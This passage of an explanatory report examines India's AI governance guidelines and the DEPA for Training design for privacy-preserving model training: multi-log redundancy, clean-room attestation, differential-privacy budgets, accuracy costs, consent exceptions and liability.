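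Relying on one operator would also create a single point of failure. In July 2025, a configuration error at Cloudflare took its widely used internet address service offline worldwide for 62 minutes, and many people lost access to almost everything online. Using several logs can reduce this risk. If each log is unavailable 1% of the time, a hospital that relies on one log loses access to it for about 88 hours a year. If the hospital instead needs receipts from any two of three logs, and the logs fail independently, it would be unable to get them for less than three hours a year.

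The logs may not fail independently. Hardenize observes that most certificate logs run the same software, so one flaw could affect several. According to *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, a 2026 analysis of which logs issuers use, most issuers other than Let's Encrypt mainly use logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. Google also makes Chrome, and the other two sell certificates. A rule requiring every AI model to have receipts from two logs should also require the logs' operators to be in different countries, run different software and have no stake in the model.

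## India's architecture for sharing data to train AI

India is making the fullest attempt so far to enforce AI rules through public digital systems. Its government wants hospitals, banks and public agencies to let developers train models on their records without handing them over. A shared system would check that the rules are followed and keep evidence of each training run. An earlier part already carries people's financial data between institutions, but the part for training AI is still only a draft handbook and demonstration software.

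### Voluntary promises and automatic checks

A committee set up by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which appeared in November 2025. The committee saw no need yet for a separate AI law. Existing laws on data protection, information technology, consumer rights and crime already bind AI companies. Most of the measures the committee adds are voluntary. It wants companies to publish their red-team results, certify their own compliance with the help of auditors or standards bodies, and report incidents to a national database without fear of a penalty. Some of these measures may become compulsory as the industry matures.

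The committee also recommends a "techno-legal" approach, in which "digital architecture enforces what law requires". Massally and colleagues proposed the same idea, complying by taking part, for public services in general. The committee would apply the approach to marking AI-generated content, protecting privacy during training, and explaining automated decisions that affect people's lives or livelihoods.

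In January 2026 the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, which advises the Indian government on science, developed the approach in a white paper. AMLEGALS's *Top 14 Insights from "Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance"* lists its four pillars: standardised automatic checks, audit trails, cheap compliance through public infrastructure, and readiness for future change. The checks would cover the whole lifecycle and, according to DSCI's *Summary of Office of PSA's Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance* (2026), include privacy tools and "AI firewalls". Mondaq's *AI Regulation in India* notes that the white paper is non-binding and isn't formal policy. According to DT Next's *Flagging governance risks*, the white paper also warns that India's AI governance is fragmented and reactive, and that deployment will probably keep outpacing the safeguards until they work at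 scale.

The guidelines divide the oversight among several bodies.

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| AI Governance Group | Coordinates policy across ministries and regulators |
| Technology and Policy Expert Committee | Advises the group |
| AI Safety Institute | Tests systems, drafts standards, explains how existing laws apply |
| MeitY | Leads on AI policy as a whole |
| Sector regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India | Monitor harms and enforce the law in their own fields |

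The white paper gives the governance group and the safety institute largely the same jobs, according to *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (New Kerala, 2026).

Voluntary participation limits automatic checks, because a shared system can enforce rules only on the companies that use it. The EU requires developers to document specified information. India's approach would give developers who participate much of the evidence ready-made, and would rely on ordinary law to govern the rest.

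### From bank statements to training data

India's system for sharing data is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA). iSPIRT, a volunteer-based technology think tank, conceived it in 2016, and a government policy body published a draft in 2020. Its first working form, launched in 2021, was the Account Aggregator, an intermediary that manages a person's consent to share financial data.

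Suppose a shopkeeper applies for a loan and the lender wants six months of her bank transactions. The Account Aggregator shows her what data the lender wants, for what purpose and for how long. If she agrees, her bank releases the data, though she can also withdraw her consent. The record of her consent can later show what she permitted.

That record is evidence of permission, but not of how the data is used. iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* acknowledges that once the lender has the data, neither the customer nor her bank can see whether the lender is using it only to score the loan. The lender might also be working out what else to sell her, or keeping the data too long.

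iSPIRT considers it impractical to ask a million patients for permission to train on their records. Removing their names gives weak protection because somebody can often match the remaining details with other data. A trained model may also have memorised some of the records. DEPA for Training is meant to deal with these problems. MeitY unveiled a draft handbook for it on 30 October 2026, according to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026).

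The design has four parts. A data exchange platform connects the organisations that hold data with developers. An electronic contract states the terms in a form that software can read and act on. Training takes place in a confidential clean room, a secure enclave that processes several parties' data together under agreed rules without showing any party the others' data. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that the model depends only slightly on any one person's data.

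### One training run with three hospitals

iSPIRT's demonstration *COVID predictive modelling* shows the procedure with sample data and three imaginary data providers named after real Indian organisations, none of which took part. With the three hospitals and the triage developer in their place, a run would go like this.

1. Registration. The hospitals and the developer register with a "data collaborative", an organisation that sets up such projects. Each hospital removes names and addresses from its records and replaces the patient numbers with codes that all three hospitals share, so that software can still find duplicates.
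2. Electronic contract. The four parties sign a contract that names the datasets, the purpose and the privacy limits. They submit it to a contract service, which stores it on a ledger that nobody can quietly edit and returns a receipt.
3. Encrypted upload. Each hospital encrypts its file and uploads it, and the developer does the same with its model. The keys stay in separate key stores. Each owner sets a policy that releases its key only to a clean room running specified software, in a specified configuration, under this contract service.
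4. Attestation. The clean room starts, and its processor signs a report on the software it is running. A verification service checks the report. If it satisfies the owners' policies, the key stores release the keys.
5. Training. The clean room decrypts and joins the three files, drops the duplicates and trains the model with added noise.
6. Release. The clean room encrypts the finished model with a key that only the developer can use. The model and the logs leave, and the records don't.
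7. Audit. An auditor compares the logs with the contract, the attestation and the amount of privacy budget spent.

This would give the health service much better evidence than the developer's own provenance record, because the hospitals sign for the data and the processor's signature identifies the training program, and the developer produces neither signature. The logs should also include the hash of the released model, to link the training run to the later stages.

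The parties would still need to trust whoever runs the machines, because the owner of the hardware can attack an enclave. In the demonstration, Microsoft's cloud stores the encrypted files and the keys, hosts the clean room and verifies its attestation, which is too many roles for one company. The demonstration also puts everybody's keys in one store for convenience, but iSPIRT says real participants would use their own. iSPIRT plans to support other clouds, which matters because it promotes the project partly as a way to avoid depending on any single provider.

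### What the privacy budget guarantees

The clean room stops the developer from reading the records, but the model leaves the room, and somebody might extract a patient's details from it. Differential privacy limits how much the model can reveal about any one patient. Compare two training runs that are identical except that only one includes Mrs Rao's record. For any set of possible results,

P(result with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

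and the same holds with the two runs swapped. Here e is about 2.718. The number ε (epsilon) is the amount of privacy budget the run spends, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails.

Suppose the hospitals set a total budget of 8 for their data and each run uses 2. These amounts simply add up, so the hospitals can permit four runs and must refuse the fifth. Every run that releases a result counts, including disappointing ones. If the developer uses three runs to try out settings, it has one left, and another developer who wants the same data has to share that budget. Records of new patients can start with a fresh budget, but the budget used on old records is never restored.

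The table translates the budget into what an insurer might learn about whether Mrs Rao's record was in the data. It leaves δ aside.

| Budget spent | Largest possible change in the odds | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 97% |

A single run with a limit of 2 gives Mrs Rao a meaningful guarantee. After four such runs, an insurer with all four models could in principle go from a 1% suspicion to near certainty without breaking the limit. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve much less. Still, a hospital that considers only the limit of 2 in each contract will overestimate how much protection its patients are guaranteed.

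Adding up the losses from each run overstates the total privacy loss. If the runs use Gaussian noise and δ is one in ten million, the exact total for four runs is about 4.3, and twelve runs would fit within 8. The contract should therefore specify both the limit and the method for calculating the total.

It should also say what counts as one person. If the software protects each record separately and Mrs Rao has visited five times, a run that uses 2 of the budget for each record may use up to 10 for her, more than the whole budget.

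The choice of δ can weaken the guarantee too. The COVID demonstration sets ε at 1, which is fairly strict, but sets δ at 0.01 for a sample of 60,000. A program that published each person's full record with 1% probability would satisfy that δ and would expose about 600 people. The usual advice is to keep δ well below one divided by the number of people, which is about 0.000017 here. The loose setting does no harm with sample data, but a hospital that copied it would get much less protection than one would expect from the ε.

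Even a strict privacy budget doesn't hide general facts. If the model learns that a certain pattern of symptoms usually means a heart attack, anyone who knows Mrs Rao's symptoms can apply that to her, whether or not her record was in the data.

### How noise lowers accuracy

Protecting privacy reduces accuracy. For example, a hospital can publish the number of patients with a condition after adding random noise whose average size is 1 divided by ε. If ε is 0.1, the published count is wrong by about 10 patients on average. That is an error of 0.1% for 10,000 patients with sprains, but 50% for 20 patients with a rare disorder.

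Training works in a similar way but with many more steps. At each update, the program limits how far any one patient's data can move the weights, then adds noise in proportion to that limit. All the updates, 20,000 in the triage example, share one privacy budget, so each can use very little of it. Patients with common complaints move the weights in similar directions, so their combined effect stands out above the noise. The effect of unusual patients may not, and the limit also tends to reduce their influence most. In triage, some of these will be the patients for whom a mistake is most dangerous.

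The guidelines state that privacy technology can reduce a model's performance on some benchmarks and make it less useful. The size of this effect in DEPA is unknown because the demonstrations don't include accuracy figures. The instructions for the COVID example list accuracy, precision and recall among the measures to compute, but show only the training error after each of five passes through the data: 0.0084, 0.4231, 0.0008, 0.0138 and 0.0489. The error after the last pass is nearly six times the error after the first. Because the example uses sample data, these figures are weak evidence about DEPA, and they don't show that the method produces a good model.

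The hospitals could measure how much the noise reduces the model's performance themselves by training the model twice in the clean room, once with noise and once without, and testing both versions on the same patients. Only the model trained with noise and the two scores would leave the clean room. Publishing the scores would also use a little of the privacy budget. The health service should ask for separate scores for rare emergencies, since most of the damage might not show up in the overall score.

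### What was running by late 2026

DEPA's parts are at very different stages.

| Part | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Account Aggregators | Live since 2021 | In regular use for sharing financial data with consent |
| DEPA Private Inferencing | One live deployment | More than 2 million answers in its first two weeks |
| DEPA for Training | Draft handbook and reference software | Five demonstrations; pilots planned |
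| Contract service | Early research prototype | Test version that developers can try |

According to iSPIRT's *DEPA for Training*, the software is a work in progress and should not be used in production. Its five demonstrations cover COVID-19 tests, brain scans, credit risk and two standard collections of small images. The two image demonstrations don't use differential privacy. iSPIRT lists fine-tuning language models as a feature it will add soon, so the triage developer would have to wait. The *Contact Ledger Service*, the software for registering contracts, is also at an early stage, and its makers published it mainly to attract research partners.

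*India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) reports that pilots are planned in finance and health care. The handbook says the framework could generate $500 billion in AI-driven value for India's economy by 2030. That forecast is ambitious, because 2030 is only about four years away and the system has yet to train a model for a real customer.

The live deployment uses an existing system to answer questions and does not train a model. A financial technology company uses it to check whether one of its customers already has an account at a certain bank. The company sends the customer's encrypted details to a clean room that holds the bank's customer list, and gets back a yes or a no. The bank never sees the details. Samyog, a non-profit set up for the purpose, approves the clean room's code and runs the service that releases the keys. iSPIRT reports that 99% of answers took less than a tenth of a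 second.

These are the designers' own figures, but they are decent evidence that attestation and the controlled release of keys can work at commercial speed. However, the question was about as simple as possible, and answering it didn't involve joining several institutions' records, drawing on a privacy budget, or training a model.

Critics have also asked what is new about DEPA. Finland has had a service for the secondary use of health data since 2019, England's National Health Service has its own secure data environments, and a project led by Penn Medicine trained a brain tumour model across 71 institutions. iSPIRT's *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy* discusses these examples and argues that India's payment system was also built from existing components, and that the gain comes from a common standard. The 71 institutions spent years negotiating their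 own legal agreements and connecting their systems, whereas DEPA would offer ready-made contracts and software.

That answer is reasonable, and the pilots could test it by measuring how long three hospitals take to go from first contact to a signed contract. If they can do it in a month, DEPA will have achieved something the older projects didn't. The common format won't have saved much time if the hospitals' lawyers still need a year to agree on what the software should enforce.

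### Once the model has left the clean room

The guidelines also caution that DEPA for Training has only a limited role in governing what a model does after training. They call for bias audits, transparency rules and sector regulation alongside it.

This weakens the promise to limit what data is used for. The contract can stop the developer from training anything except a triage model. It can also forbid the developer from selling that model to an insurer that wants to predict expensive illnesses. But once the developer has decrypted the model on its own server, no software enforces that ban. The hospitals would have to discover the sale and go to court, as with a paper contract.

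They could keep more control by combining the two newer parts of DEPA. The contract could require the finished model to run only in a clean room, and the key service would then release the model's key only to software that answers triage requests. The developer might refuse, since this would limit its freedom. But the arrangement would also let the nurses' software confirm which model had answered, so the health service has a good reason to ask for it.

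### Consent and its exceptions

India's 2023 Digital Personal Data Protection Act requires free, informed and specific consent. Companies have until May 2027 to comply fully, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *India's DPDPA and AI* (2026). NDTV's *India's AI Summit 2026* objects that neither the Act nor the draft rules explained how consent and purpose limits apply when personal data is used to train a model. The guidelines list the same questions as unresolved, including whether purpose limits are compatible with how modern AI works.

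The main question for the hospitals is whether de-identified records in a clean room still count as personal data. iSPIRT has written that clean rooms remove the need for consent to data sharing because no raw data reaches a third party. But the handbook warns that simple anonymisation fails because people can be re-identified. If a court agrees and treats the records as personal data, the hospitals will need consent or a legal exception, even with a flawless attestation.

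In its later reply to critics, iSPIRT accepts that consent remains necessary where the law requires it, but argues that relying on consent alone can do harm. Its best example is a Canadian stroke registry that required each patient's consent in 2004. Of the patients who consented, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who didn't. If half the patients had consented, the registry would have shown a death rate of 6.9% instead of the true 14.3%. Such data would include too few of the sickest patients, a serious flaw for training a triage model.

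The example is a strong argument against asking each patient to opt in, but a much weaker one against telling patients about the project and letting them opt out. An opt-out would respect some people's objections without losing the data of everyone who was too ill to sign a form.

iSPIRT also argues that consent to training can't really be withdrawn, because nobody can reliably remove one person's influence from a finished model without retraining it. That is true, and it is equally true of a model trained through DEPA. Differential privacy offers a partial answer by limiting how much any one record mattered in the first place. With a budget of 1 or 2 a patient might find that reassuring, but with 8 the limit is too loose to offer much comfort.

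### Who is liable, and who benefits

If a patient's details leak from the triage model, the patient could blame the hospitals, the developer, the data collaborative, the cloud company or whoever approved the clean room's code. The guidelines concede that Indian law doesn't clearly assign responsibility among the companies that build and use AI. The Information Technology Act of 2000 defines "intermediary" so broadly that the term includes telephone companies and cyber cafes. The committee wants the Act amended and favours graded liability, which depends on each party's function, the risk and the care the party took.

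iSPIRT's answer for DEPA is that the data collaborative takes responsibility for compliance. It expects most collaboratives to be for-profit companies that collect the developer's payment, cover their own costs and pass the rest to the data's owners. A collaborative would therefore earn money from the runs it is supposed to police, much as an auditor depends on the client's fee. It might also have too little money to compensate a million patients. The electronic contract could require insurance, and the hospitals should insist on that before they upload anything.

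Critics of the handbook say that it benefits institutions and model builders but overlooks the people whose data they use. iSPIRT replies that one person's data is worth almost nothing alone, but a collaborative could bargain for royalties or early access to a treatment. The logs would help because they record which datasets went into which model. But iSPIRT says that public infrastructure shouldn't impose one business model. DEPA would make such payments possible, but patients would receive them only if somebody negotiated the terms for them.

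Another concern is state power. The data protection law lets organisations process personal data without consent for "certain legitimate uses", which include state welfare functions, employment and medical emergencies. In *The consent that was not*, Singh (2026) finds each exception defensible but fears that together they leave the consent requirement with little effect. India's Supreme Court held in 2017 that any restriction on privacy must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and Singh doubts that all the exceptions would meet that test. She also acknowledges the defenders' argument that a hospital can't pause emergency care to collect a signature and a government can't ask for one before every welfare payment.

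DEPA's designers present it as an alternative to pooling everyone's data in the hands of the state, because each institution keeps its own records. This makes quiet, wholesale copying harder, but it doesn't help much when the state is on both sides of the contract. For example, one ministry might hold the welfare records and another might want a model that predicts which claimants are cheating. The two could sign an electronic contract, stay within the privacy budget and produce perfect logs, and the clean room would correctly attest that the run followed the agreed terms. Differential privacy would protect the people in the training data, but not the claimants whom the model later flagged. Those claimants would need a court to decide whether the project was proportionate, and they could hardly bring a case unless someone outside the two ministries was allowed to read the ledger.
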